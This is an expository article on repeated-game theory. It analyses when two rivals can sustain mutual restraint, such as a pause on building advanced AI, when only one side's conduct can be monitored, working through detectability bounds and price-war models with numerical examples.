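# Cooperation between two rivals when only one can be monitored

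## Restraint as a repeated game and the four ways of monitoring it

Cooperation under one-sided monitoring is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Two rivals would both be better off if both refrained from something, such as building more missiles or cutting prices, but each would be better off still if it alone broke the agreement. One rival acts openly but has little evidence of what the other does. No court can enforce the agreement, so it lasts only if each side judges that keeping it is in its own interest. An example would be an agreement between two countries to pause building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, where one country is much harder to monitor than the other.

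The visible rival is A, the transparent side, and the hidden one is B, the opaque side. In each period, such as a quarter or a year, each side chooses to pause or advance without knowing the other's choice for that period. The payoffs below list A's result first, then B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A advances** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Zero here stands for an unrestrained race, and the other numbers measure how much better or worse than that each side fares.

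Suppose the two play only once. If B pauses, A gets 2 by advancing and 1 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 0 by advancing and −1 by pausing. Advancing gives A one unit more whatever B does, so it is A's dominant choice, and the same holds for B. But each side's advance also lowers the other side's payoff by two. Both therefore advance and get 0, though each would have got 1 if both had paused.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first tested it in 1950, when they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Monitoring does not help players who meet only once. Even if A saw exactly what B chose the moment B chose it, A would have no later move in which to use that information.

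### What repetition changes

When two players expect to meet again, each can make its future conduct depend on what the other does now. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) compared repetition to an enforcement mechanism that does some of what courts do when contracts are binding. How effective this mechanism is depends on how much the players value future payoffs. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures this as the value today of one unit of payoff due next period.

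The value of d is below 1 because people prefer to have good things sooner and because the relationship may end before the next period. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, combined the two by dividing the chance that the game continues by one plus the rate of time preference. With a 10% chance each year that the rivalry ends for outside reasons, and a time preference of 5% a year, d is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86. Longer periods lower d. If the two sides could respond to each other only every five years, the same rates would give a d of about 0.46.

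Now let both sides follow a permanent trigger strategy: pause in the first period, go on pausing as long as both have always paused, and advance for ever after any breach. Assume for the moment that each sees exactly what the other does. A side that keeps the bargain gets 1 in every period. A side that breaks it gets 2 once, while the other is still pausing, and 0 from then on. To compare the two streams, economists multiply each discounted sum by (1 − d), so that a steady 1 counts as 1. The breach is then worth 2(1 − d), and keeping the bargain pays if

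1 ≥ 2(1 − d), that is, if d ≥ 1/2.

Each side faces the same comparison in every later period, so a side that has no reason to cheat today will have none next year, provided its payoffs and patience don't change. A and B don't need to be equally patient, but each side's discount factor must clear the threshold of 1/2.

In general, the discount factor d must be at least (T − R)/(T − P) to sustain restraint, where T is the payoff to a player who cheats alone, R the payoff to mutual restraint and P the payoff once punishment begins. In Rasmusen's example, restraint is worth 7, cheating 8 and punishment 0, so a discount factor of 0.125 is enough. In Aumann's example, one player can take 100 at once instead of 10, and d must be at least 0.9. A pause is therefore more fragile the more a rival would gain from a single undisturbed period of advance.

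The formula leaves out the −1 that a side receives when it pauses alone because, as Rasmusen explains, a player's own cheating never leads to that payoff. The loss still matters to a side that doubts the other's good faith, since it would suffer that loss if it trusted the other to pause and the other did not.

A threat deters only if the side that made it would carry it out. In the payoff table, A would do so because once B has switched to advancing for good, A's best reply is to advance as well, which also punishes B. Aumann's example is harder because the injured player can punish only by reducing both payoffs to zero, which it does not want to do. As a remedy, Aumann describes a second layer of threats, in which a player who fails to punish is punished next.

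### The folk theorem

The trigger strategy is one case of a much wider result called the folk theorem. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used the simple threat described above, that after any breach everyone permanently reverts to what they would do in a single play. With this threat, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that leave each of them better off than the one-shot outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to harsher punishments. They showed that two patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to when it defends itself as well as it can.

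The extension adds nothing for A and B. Either side can secure 0 by advancing, and neither can force the other below that, so the lowest payoff each can be held to is also its one-shot payoff. If d is close enough to 1, the two can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both get more than 0, including unequal ones. For example, if A always pauses and B is allowed to advance in one period out of four, A averages 0.5 and B averages 1.25. Patient players could sustain this because even A does better than in a race.

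Three assumptions carry the result. One is patience. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which the change is abrupt: below a discount factor of 1/2 the players defect in every period, and at 1/2 a crowd of other equilibria appears, mutual cooperation among them. (An equilibrium is a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone.)

Another condition is that the players know of no last period. If they knew that period 20 was the end, both would advance in it, since nothing could follow. Period 19 would then have no influence on period 20, so both would advance there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Cooperation depends more on uncertainty about the end than on the length of the game. Rasmusen contrasts a game that lasts exactly eight periods with one that has an expected length of eight. After seven periods, the first has one period left,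 while the second, if it is still going, can be expected to last eight more. The theorem also fails if the chance of the game ending rises towards certainty over time, even if it never gets there. A pause with a fixed expiry date and no prospect of renewal has a known last period, so cooperation can unravel in the same way. In practice the unravelling is less complete than the logic suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length behave much like people in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds. The chance of the game ending must also lie outside the players' control, a condition that fails if a rival's secret advance could end the contest.

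The remaining assumption is that players observe each other's actions. The trigger strategy needs something to set it off.

Even where all three hold, the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. If each rival expects the other to advance in every period whatever happens, its best plan is to do the same. Permanent mutual advance is therefore an equilibrium at every discount factor, including those at which restraint would be worthwhile. Rasmusen showed more generally that almost any pattern of moves over a finite stretch can be part of some equilibrium when the players are patient. So an observer who sees two rivals race for ten years cannot conclude that restraint was impossible.

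Laboratory results support the cautious reading. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium could support it. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had people at New York University play a version in which every action was visible and each round had a 90% chance of leading to another. That chance acts as a discount factor of 0.9, well above the 0.26 or so that the formula above requires. Yet once the players had some experience, they cooperated in only 46% of their choices. A and B therefore have to come to expect restraint from each other as well as meet the threshold.

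### Who sees what

A monitoring structure is a list of the signals that players may receive and the probability of each signal for each combination of actions. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) sorts these structures into perfect, public and private.

Under perfect monitoring, every player sees every action exactly. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road display their prices on boards, so each sees the other's price cuts within the hour.

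Under imperfect public monitoring, the players all see the same evidence about each other's actions but not the actions themselves. Wolitzky's example is a group of firms that each decide how much to produce and then observe the market price. The price may be low because a firm overproduced or because demand was weak. The firms cannot tell which, but they all know that the others see the same price, so they can agree beforehand on how to respond to a low one.

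Under private monitoring, each player has its own evidence. For example, the firms might instead set prices in confidential deals and each see only its own sales. A firm that loses customers may then suspect a rival of undercutting it, while the rival, whose sales have not fallen, does not know about the suspicion. Such games are much harder to analyse, and Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traced the difficulty to the players' lack of common information.

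Monitoring between A and B is one-sided, much as it is between a shop and its regular customer. *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) models a case in which both parties see whether the customer buys, but only the seller knows the quality of the fruit shipped. Because good fruit sometimes spoils on the way, a customer who opens a bad box cannot be sure the seller is to blame. The paper notes that the same model fits an employer who judges a worker's effort from imperfect results. It fits two rivals less well, because the customer has no wish to cheat and wants only to buy good fruit and avoid bad. A is as tempted to advance as B, and pauses in full view only as long as the future benefits make that worthwhile.

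One-sided monitoring can be public or private, because whose conduct is observed is a separate matter from who holds the evidence. If A and B both receive the same inspection report about B, the signal is public. If A instead receives intelligence about B that B knows nothing about, the signal is private. Bhaskar and van Damme's customer also has a private signal, because the seller never learns what arrived. In an extreme case of one-sided monitoring, A's actions are fully visible and B's are not visible at all. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, calls this kind of monitoring "partial", meaning that a player sees each action either perfectly or not at all.

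A needs signals because it cannot infer B's conduct from its own results. The table gives A 1 when B pauses and −1 when B advances, but these payoffs are averages. Aoyagi and colleagues built their noisy games the same way. A player who cooperated received 46 points after a good signal about the partner and 8 after a bad one, which averages out at 42.2 if the partner cooperated and 11.8 if not. Players learned nothing from their points that they had not already learned from the signal. It is natural to assume the same of a technological race, because the harm from a rival's hidden lead may come long after the work that produced it.

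Aoyagi and colleagues kept the average payoffs fixed and varied only what each player saw. In the public version, both players saw the same two signals, one about each player, and each signal was wrong 10% of the time. In the private version, each player saw only the signal about the other. Experienced players cooperated in 58% of choices under public signals, 46% under private signals and 46% under perfect monitoring, so noise at that level did not by itself end cooperation. All three versions were symmetrical, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when one player is watched closely and the other poorly.

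### Hidden acts, late news and unknown aims

A may face three separate difficulties with a closed rival, B. A may be unable to see what B does, may see it late, or may see it at once and still not know what B wants. People often conflate these difficulties when they say a closed rival "cannot be trusted" or "cannot be verified".

The simplest case is late news, in which A eventually learns exactly what B did, but B can advance for k periods before A responds. B's gain from a breach is then 2 in each of those periods, and the condition for B to keep the bargain changes from d ≥ 1/2 to dᵏ ≥ 1/2. B's discount factor d must be at least 0.71 if A responds after two periods, and 0.84 if A responds after four. B must therefore be more patient for the bargain to hold, but the delay never leads A to punish B when B has kept its word.

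If A has only noisy evidence of what B does, some bad signals will come in periods when B was complying. If A punishes B whenever it sees a bad signal, it will sometimes punish B for a breach that never happened, which hurts both. Noisy monitoring also shares the problem of delayed monitoring, because a breach may go several periods without leaving a trace.

Wolitzky lists uncertainty about a rival's aims as a separate extension of the basic model. A may see every move B makes but not know what a lone advance is worth to B. If it is worth 2, as in the table, B will keep the bargain at any discount factor of at least 1/2, but if it is worth 5, B needs a discount factor of at least 0.8. The two types of rival may behave identically for years, and A cannot tell by watching which type B is until B advances.

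Doubt about a rival's aims can even help cooperation. In a game with a known last period, two players certain of each other's calculations defect from the start. If each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to returning cooperation, both may cooperate until close to the end, since neither wants to be the first to reveal that it has no such commitment. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that small doubts of the right kind can support any outcome that patient players could reach in an endless game. Doubt about a rival's actions has no comparable benefit for a player that must decide when to punish.

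Inspectors and sensors give A a clearer view of B's acts, and faster reporting lets A learn of them sooner. Neither shows what B would do with a lead. A learns about that from B's interests and from how B has behaved when it had little to lose by cheating.

### Numbers for the evidence about B

Some hypothetical figures show how these difficulties weigh against each other. Suppose both sides can see everything A does, but B's conduct is monitored through a single signal each period, which either raises an alarm or stays quiet. An alarm comes in 5% of periods in which B complies (the false-alarm rate, p) and 30% of periods in which B advances in secret (the detection rate, q). Each period's signal depends only on what B did in that period. The same figures apply whether the alarm is public or reaches only A.

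An alarm is six times as likely when B cheats as when it complies, so it is evidence of cheating, but weak evidence. A rival that cheats constantly escapes notice in 70% of periods and can expect its first alarm after a little over three periods. A rival that never cheats can expect an alarm about once in twenty periods, and has a 64% chance of at least one in a run of twenty. Subjects in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues had clearer signals, which exposed a defection nine times in ten.

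How A should interpret a single alarm also depends on what it believed beforehand. If A had put the chance that B was cheating at 10%, an alarm raises it to 40%. A then has reason for serious suspicion, but B is still more likely than not to have kept the bargain.

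## How much the opaque side's conduct must show

Suppose the alarm about B went off in 5% of periods whether B paused or advanced. A would still receive a signal every period but would learn nothing from it about B's conduct. Cooperation then provably fails, however patient the two sides are.

### When B's conduct leaves no trace

Assume that everything A observes is equally likely whether B pauses or advances. A may still see a great deal, including its own past choices and alarms that go off at random.

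Under any plan, A's move in each period can depend only on what A has observed so far. B's choices don't change the probabilities of those observations, so they don't change the probabilities of A's later moves.

If B's plan includes a pause in some period, B could advance in that period instead and then carry on as though it had paused. It would gain one unit at once, whatever A does in that period, and lose nothing later, because the chances of A's future moves being friendly or hostile would stay the same. So no plan that includes a pause can be B's best plan, and B advances in every period.

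A can follow this reasoning too, so it expects its rival to advance in every period. Against such a rival, A gets −1 whenever it pauses and 0 whenever it advances, so any plan that has it pause leaves it worse off than always advancing. Both sides therefore advance in every period, as if they had met only once. This result holds for any discount factor d, even 0.999.

A's transparency does not stop B from cheating. Because B sees everything A does, B can punish A for cheating, which deals with A's temptation but not B's. B might promise to pause for as long as A pauses, but A knows that B would profit from breaking the promise and that no one would notice. Pausing first to show good faith doesn't help either, because B gains one unit by advancing whether or not A pauses. If A advanced at random now and then to keep B honest, it would punish B just as often whether B had kept the bargain or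 broken it.

A neutral third party could not make the agreement work either. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) analysed a version of the game in which a mediator receives all the evidence and privately recommends a move to each player. This lets the players reach at least as many outcomes as they could by using the evidence themselves. But if none of the evidence depends on B's conduct, the mediator has no basis for treating an honest B differently from a dishonest one.

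Records that B keeps about itself may be no more useful than having no records. When a mediator must rely on the players' own reports, Sugaya and Wolitzky count only the evidence that remains after a cheating player has falsified its reports as well as it can. Suppose the alarm were a meter that only B could read. B could advance in every period and report an alarm at random in 5% of them, the same pattern an honest B would produce.

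### When A's own results give B away

The proof fails if A can work out B's conduct from its own payoff. In the payoff table, B's advance cuts A's payoff from 1 to −1. If A received and noticed that payoff in the same period, it would know what B had done and could respond.

Wolitzky notes that in most applications it is natural to assume that players observe their own payoffs, which then act as an extra signal. Treating the payoffs in the table as averages, with the payoff a player actually receives depending only on the signal and its own action, removes this extra signal when the evidence is noisy. This can't work when B leaves no trace. The signals would then have the same probabilities whatever B did, so A's average payoff from pausing would also be the same and could not be 1 in one case and −1 in the other. So the proof applies only if A cannot see its own results while there is still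 time to act on them.

Rivals can sometimes cooperate even if they see the results of each other's conduct only occasionally. In *What you get is what you see*, Ashkenazi-Golan and Lehrer (2019) studied games between two players who usually see neither the other's actions nor their own payoffs, but have some chance of seeing their own payoffs. If the players are patient enough and can communicate, even at a cost, they can reach any strictly efficient payoff.

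In a technological race, the more likely difficulty is that the harm shows up late. If it eventually exposes B's breach beyond doubt, the condition for a response after k periods, dᵏ ≥ 1/2, applies. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9/1.05, B keeps the bargain if A responds after four years ((0.9/1.05)⁴ ≈ 0.54) but not if A takes five ((0.9/1.05)⁵ ≈ 0.46).

The proof also assumes that B would rather advance alone than share in mutual restraint, which may not be true of every rival.

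### A limit on the temptation that evidence can control

Most evidence lies somewhere between no trace and a full view. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed how much patience is needed to make up for weak evidence. In any equilibrium, and for any player,

gain from deviating ≤ √( d/(1 − d) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The gain, the detectability and the variance are averages over the whole course of play, weighted toward early periods because of discounting. If a proposed agreement violates the inequality for B, at some point B would do better by cheating, so the agreement is not an equilibrium.

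B's gain from deviating is the increase in its average payoff if it advances whenever the agreement requires it to pause. Each such advance adds one unit, so if B is supposed to pause in 80% of periods, the gain is 0.8.

The factor d/(1 − d) is the weight of all future periods together relative to the present one. It is 1 when d is 0.5, 4 when d is 0.8 and 9 when d is 0.9.

Payoff variance measures how much B's payoff changes while both sides follow the agreement. If A saw everything, it could threaten a punishment it never had to carry out, and B's payoff would always stay at 1. But A's evidence is noisy, so alarms also occur when B has behaved well, and A can't tell these from alarms caused by cheating. If B's payoff didn't change after false alarms, it wouldn't change after real ones either, and the agreement wouldn't deter B from cheating.

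Detectability measures how far B's cheating shifts the probabilities of the signals. For each signal, take the difference between its probability when B complies and its probability when B cheats, square the difference, and divide by the probability when B complies. The sum over all signals is the detectability, which statisticians know as the chi-squared divergence. With a false-alarm rate p and a detection rate q, it is

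(q − p)²/p + (q − p)²/(1 − p).

For B, with p at 0.05 and q at 0.30, detectability is 0.0625/0.05 + 0.0625/0.95, or about 1.32. Quiet periods contribute only 0.07 of that, because they are nearly as common when B cheats as when it complies. For comparison, the signals in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, which were wrong one time in ten, have a detectability of about 7.1.

Because the formula divides by p, an alarm that rarely sounds without cause is much more useful than one that often does. With a false-alarm rate of 40% and a detection rate of 65%, the gap would still be 25 percentage points, but the detectability would be only 0.26.

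### Why the limit holds

The reasoning behind the bound starts from a single period. Let D be the amount by which B's prospects, measured as its average payoff from the next period on, are worse after an alarm than after a quiet period. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from p to q, so the expected punishment for cheating is (q − p)D. If B is honest, the variance of its prospects is p(1 − p)D². With one alarm, multiplying this variance by the detectability and taking the square root gives exactly the expected punishment, (q − p)D.

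When there are many possible signals, the equality becomes an upper limit because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the average product of two varying quantities can't exceed the product of their typical sizes (the square roots of their average squares). Here, one quantity is how strongly each signal points to cheating, and the other is how much B's prospects change after it. The expected punishment reaches its limit when the two are proportional, so that the most incriminating signals carry the heaviest penalties. Wolitzky concludes in *Topics in Repeated Games* that detectability and variance must both be large to deter cheating.

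With d at 0.9, an advance that gains B one unit today is deterred only if the drop D is at least 0.44, since 0.1 × 1 must be no more than 0.9 × 0.25 × D. An honest B will suffer that drop in about one period in twenty. With d at 0.8, D would have to be 1, the entire difference between unbroken restraint and an endless race. B never has that much to lose if its future already includes some punishment for false alarms.

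The rest of the proof adds up these drops over time. B's prospects are averages of B's future payoffs, so if the prospects have to change after each period's signal, the payoffs must change too. Discounting means that they must change fairly soon. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore add up the variance needed in each period. The total can't be larger than the variance that the agreement actually produces in B's payoffs, and a final averaging step turns this comparison into the bound.

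Because of the square root, patience helps less than proportionally. If the weight of the future, d/(1 − d), rises a hundredfold, the largest temptation that the same evidence and variance can control rises only tenfold. Wolitzky explains this by imagining that A collects evidence over a long review before deciding whether to punish. The longest useful review lasts roughly 1/(1 − d) periods, or about a hundred periods when d is 0.99. In a hundred periods of good behaviour, B would set off five alarms on average, though chance would commonly move the count up or down by two. A single secret advance adds only a quarter of an alarm to the expected count, so it seldom changes A's decision. Occasional cheating is therefore much harder to deter than constant cheating, which a long review would easily catch because it would set off about thirty alarms.

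### The bound applied to A and B

Suppose that A and B aim to pause together 80% of the time, with both advancing in the remaining 20%. B's gain from always advancing is 0.8. Cheating is possible only in the periods when B is supposed to pause, so average detectability is 0.8 × 1.32, or about 1.05. B's payoff is 1 in 80% of periods and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The bound then requires

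0.8 ≤ √( d/(1 − d) × 1.05 × 0.16 ).

Squaring both sides gives a minimum of about 3.8 for d/(1 − d), so d must be at least about 0.79. With perfect evidence, a d of 0.5 would be enough to sustain restraint all the time.

A higher level of mutual restraint requires more patience, because payoff variance shrinks as punishment becomes rarer. The table below gives the lowest discount factor that the bound allows for each of two levels, again assuming that both sides advance in the remaining periods.

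| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Detectability | Lowest d for 80% restraint | Lowest d for 95% restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| 40% | 65% | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 2% | 27% | 3.19 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 50% | 4.26 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

At the yearly discount factor of 0.86, and given B's evidence, mutual restraint could hold in at most about 87% of periods. To raise that limit to 95%, A would need either to cut its false-alarm rate to about 2% without narrowing the gap between that rate and its detection rate, or to raise its detection rate to around 50%. If cheating only raised the alarm rate from 5% to 10%, even 80% restraint would require patience that few governments have.

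The figure of 0.79 also depends on what happens in the other 20% of periods. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, which uses the same payoff table, the variance is greatest when A advances alone in half of those periods and B advances alone in the other half. B's payoff then ranges from −1 to 2, its variance rises to 0.49, and the lowest discount factor that the bound allows falls to about 0.58. An agreement that hurts one side while benefiting the other can therefore make better use of the same evidence than one that punishes both.

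Reviewing the agreement more often does not remove the ceiling on mutual restraint. If A and B reviewed it every month instead of every year, the discount factor d would rise from 0.86 to about 0.987, but each review would have less new evidence to go on. If a month brought one-twelfth of the year's detectability, the ceiling would rise only from 87% to 88%. The ceiling depends mainly on the ratio of detectability to 1 − d, and both shrink together as periods get shorter. Monthly reviews would let A respond sooner to a breach it has discovered, but they would make B's conduct easier to detect only if they brought in more evidence over the year.

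The theorem assumes that every signal can occur whatever the players do, so it doesn't cover a side whose actions are seen perfectly, but the same calculation can be done for A if B's information about A is right 99% of the time. A's detectability is then about 97, and for 80% restraint the bound would allow a discount factor as low as 0.05. A still needs at least 0.5, because below that A gains by cheating even when discovery is certain. The inequality must hold for each player separately, so A's high detectability can't make up for B's low detectability, and spending money to make A still more visible wouldn't loosen the limit on the agreement.

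The assumption about signals also matters for B. Some evidence, such as a photograph of a banned facility in operation, could arise only from cheating. If such proof turned up in 30% of the periods in which B cheated and never otherwise, detectability would be infinite and the bound would set no limit. A would never punish an innocent B, and A's threat to advance for ever once proof appeared would sustain unbroken restraint at any discount factor above about 0.77. The alarm in the running example is much weaker because it can also go off when B has not cheated.

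### What passing the test does not show

An agreement that violates the bound cannot last, but one that satisfies it may also fail. For 80% restraint, the gap is small in this case. The bound requires d to be at least 0.79, and a trigger strategy can reach that level of restraint with B's evidence if d is at least about 0.83. For low levels of restraint, the bound is too generous. If the two sides paused together in only 10% of periods and both advanced otherwise, the bound would allow a discount factor of 0.46, but no discount factor below 0.5 could sustain even that much restraint.

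Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − d, the players can sustain almost any payoffs that leave each better off than in the one-shot game. This result needs stronger assumptions. The signals must be public, each player's conduct must produce its own independent signal, and no signal may be too rare relative to 1 − d. A very rare signal can add a lot to detectability, but A would need an enormous penalty to make use of it, and B can lose only as much as the agreement is worth.

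There is a wide range between "too small" and "large enough" in which neither result settles whether an agreement can work. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculated both limits for the same payoff table, with equally good public evidence about both sides and very short periods. An average payoff of 0.8 requires the ratio of detectability to 1 − d to be at least 1, but their proof that the players can reach that payoff applies only when the ratio is at least about 85. For an average payoff of 0.9, the limits are 2 and about 340. At a discount factor of 0.86, B's evidence gives a ratio of about 9, which lies between the limits for both payoffs. In that range, the only way to find out whether an agreement can work is to write down a specific plan and check whether either side would gain by departing from it.

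The impossibility result covers private evidence as well as public, because it holds even when a mediator receives every signal and uses it as well as possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that something like the converse also holds for private evidence if a mediator is available, but they leave the proof to future work. If A's only evidence about B is secret intelligence, A can therefore use the bound to rule an agreement out, but can't count on an agreement to hold just because it satisfies the bound.

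## Punishing on noisy evidence

In the simplest plan, A and B both pause until an alarm about B sounds, then both advance for an agreed number of periods before pausing again. This assumes that both sides see every alarm, so they always agree on which phase they are in. Economists worked out the losses from such plans by studying price-fixing cartels, whose members often can't see whether the others are keeping the bargain.

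### Price wars in which nobody cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which firms see the market price but not each other's output or the random changes in demand. The firms all restrict output as long as the market price stays above an agreed trigger price. When it falls below the trigger, they all spend a fixed number of periods producing what they would without a cartel, and then restrict output again.

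A firm that overproduces earns more immediately, but it also lowers the price and makes a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger price and length of war, the added risk offsets the added profit and no firm cheats. Price wars still happen in the model, but only when weak demand takes the price below the trigger.

Green and Porter showed that a stable cartel that depends on price wars can produce sudden falls in prices followed by recoveries. Economists had often taken this pattern as a sign that a cartel had broken down and then re-formed, and some argued that regulators could leave such industries alone because competition was already breaking up the cartels. Green and Porter thought American rail freight in the 1880s was a likely case of a stable cartel with price wars. In an example with figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, each normal week has a 2.5% chance of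 setting off a price war, and each war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel would spend about four-fifths of its time at the restricted output. Similarly, if A and B pause for years and then race for a while, their agreement has not necessarily failed.

### Why A must punish a rival it believes

If the plan works, B never cheats. A knows B's payoffs and can work out that B has no reason to cheat, so an alarm does not change A's mind. In the earlier example, an alarm raised A's estimate of the chance that B was cheating from 10% to 40%, but only because A already had some doubt. If A's estimate is zero before the alarm, it is still zero afterward. The plan nonetheless requires A to start advancing after an alarm A believes is false.

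Green and Porter explain why cartel members in this position don't ignore the low price. The firms restrict output only because they expect a low price to start a price war. If they ignored low prices, a firm would risk nothing by overproducing, so every firm would. Likewise, if A ignored every alarm it thought was false, B could advance in secret without consequences, and A would no longer have good reason to think the alarms were false.

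Once the punishment starts, neither side can gain by refusing to take part alone, because advancing is the best reply to a rival that advances. But both would gain if they agreed to call the punishment off, and if B expects that to happen, alarms no longer deter B from cheating. A treaty could reduce this risk by making the punishment automatic, but A's government would still have to resume a race it wants to avoid, against a rival it believes has kept its word.

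### What false alarms cost

The loss from punishing on false alarms has a simple formula. Let v be B's average payoff from a period of pause onwards, including any later punishments, and let D again be the drop in that average after an alarm. A secret advance gains B an amount g today, which is 1 in the payoff table, and raises the chance of an alarm from p to q. Today's payoff has a weight of 1 − d in the average and everything later has a weight of d, so B complies if

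d(q − p)D ≥ (1 − d)g.

An honest B gets 1 today but still faces the drop with probability p. Its average payoff is therefore

v = (1 − d) × 1 + d(v − pD), or v = 1 − pdD/(1 − d).

A larger drop costs an honest B more, so the best plan uses the smallest one that still deters cheating. At that point the two sides of the inequality are equal, and dD/(1 − d) = g/(q − p). Substituting this into the equation for v gives

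v = 1 − pg/(q − p) = 1 − g/(L − 1),

where L = q/p is how many times more likely an alarm is when B cheats than when it complies.

For B, p is 5% and q is 30%, so L is 6 and the best average payoff is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. B loses a fifth of the value of restraint to punishments for breaches that never happened. A loses a fifth too, although everyone can see that A has kept the bargain. This is an example of value burning, because what B loses in a punishment disappears instead of going to A.

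Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, reached the same formula for a game in which only one player's conduct is hard to see. That player deals with a series of short-lived partners whose actions are public. The partners have no reason to cheat an honest player, whereas A is tempted to advance. But B would see A advance, so the two can answer any breach by A with a permanent race. With an average payoff of 0.8 at stake, A keeps the bargain if d is at least 0.6.

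Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, showed that in Green and Porter's model, among plans that treat all firms alike, one of the best uses only two levels of output. The firms don't need a more elaborate plan with mild responses to weak evidence and severe ones to strong evidence.

Since g is 1, L must be greater than 2 for the plan to achieve anything. The table applies the formula to several combinations of false-alarm and detection rates.

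| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | L | Best average payoff | Lowest d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 1.6 | 0 | none |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 0 | none |
| 5% | 30% | 6 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 2% | 27% | 13.5 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Cutting false alarms to 2% gives a slightly higher payoff than raising detection to 50%, but it requires more patience because B still has a good chance of cheating unnoticed. With the evidence in the first row, the general bound on incentives would allow a very patient pair to pause together 80% of the time, but a plan that punishes both sides can't sustain any restraint.

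A and B could also reduce the loss by making cheating less tempting. Porter showed that the firms in Green and Porter's model do best if they restrict output a little less than a monopoly would, giving up some profit in normal times to have fewer or shorter price wars. Suppose A and B allowed limited development during the pause, and this reduced the value of restraint from 1 to 0.95 but halved the gain from cheating to 0.5. Each would then average 0.95 − 0.5/5 = 0.85, more than the 0.8 from a stricter pause.

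### How long the punishment must last

While the pause lasts, B can expect an average of about 0.8, so each period of punishment costs it about 0.8. Cheating raises the chance of punishment by 0.25, so each period of punishment adds 0.2 to the expected cost of cheating. If B cared about the future as much as the present, five periods would offset the gain of 1. With discounting, a punishment lasting T periods deters B if

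d + d² + … + dᵀ ≥ 5.

If the punishment never ends, the sum on the left is d/(1 − d), so d must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. A less patient B would cheat even if a single alarm ended the agreement forever.

At a discount factor of 0.95, six periods of punishment are enough. At the yearly discount factor of 0.86 from the earlier example, the punishment would have to last twelve years. Few governments could credibly promise to continue a dangerous race for that long because of one ambiguous signal.

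More patience shortens the necessary punishment towards five periods but doesn't recover the lost 0.2. An honest B sets off a false alarm once in every twenty periods of pause on average. If five periods of racing follow, the two sides pause in twenty periods out of every twenty-five, or 80% of the time. The lengths of the pause and the punishment depend on the quality of the evidence and the temptation to cheat, which patience doesn't change.

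Patient rivals can also lose a lot by punishing for too long. With permanent punishment after the first alarm, the average payoff is 0.8 when d is 5/6, but it falls to 0.51 when d is 0.95 and 0.17 when d is 0.99. A false alarm will almost certainly end the pause at some point, and the more weight the players give to the distant future, the more this lowers their average payoff.

### Why checking more often can hurt

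Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) found in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that when evidence is weak, checking more often and reporting the results sooner can make cooperation harder. If players see each other's actions perfectly, lowering the interest rate, shortening the period for which each action is fixed, and shortening the delay before they receive information all have the same effect. If monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps, but when the rate is already low, shorter periods and faster reporting always reduce the scope for cooperation. In an earlier version of the paper (1988), they noted that shortening the periods can remove every incentive to cooperate.

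A two-period example shows how slower reporting can help. Suppose a neutral inspectorate records the alarms about B and reports them to both sides only after every second period. A and B start racing only if alarms sounded in both periods. The chance of this is 0.25% if B complies throughout (5% of 5%) and 1.5% if it cheats once (30% of 5%). Cheating once still makes a race six times as likely, but the same threat now deters cheating in both periods. An honest B therefore bears the loss from the threat once every two periods instead of every period, and its average payoff rises from 0.8 to about 0.9.

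This works only if B doesn't know the result of the first period when it acts in the second. If B knew the first period was quiet, it could cheat in the second without risk. Delayed reporting also requires a much harsher punishment, because one breach raises the chance of two alarms by only 1.25 percentage points. The threatened loss has to be worth about eighty periods of restraint, so d must be at least about 0.99. A and B could not use this plan at a yearly discount factor of 0.86.

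### Rare bad news and rare good news

The effect of more frequent reviews also depends on the kind of evidence. According to Fudenberg and Levine, Pearce and his co-authors showed that rare events that point to cheating support cooperation better than rare events that point to compliance. A leaked document about banned work would point to cheating. An inspection that cleared B's facilities would point to compliance, and its absence would suggest cheating.

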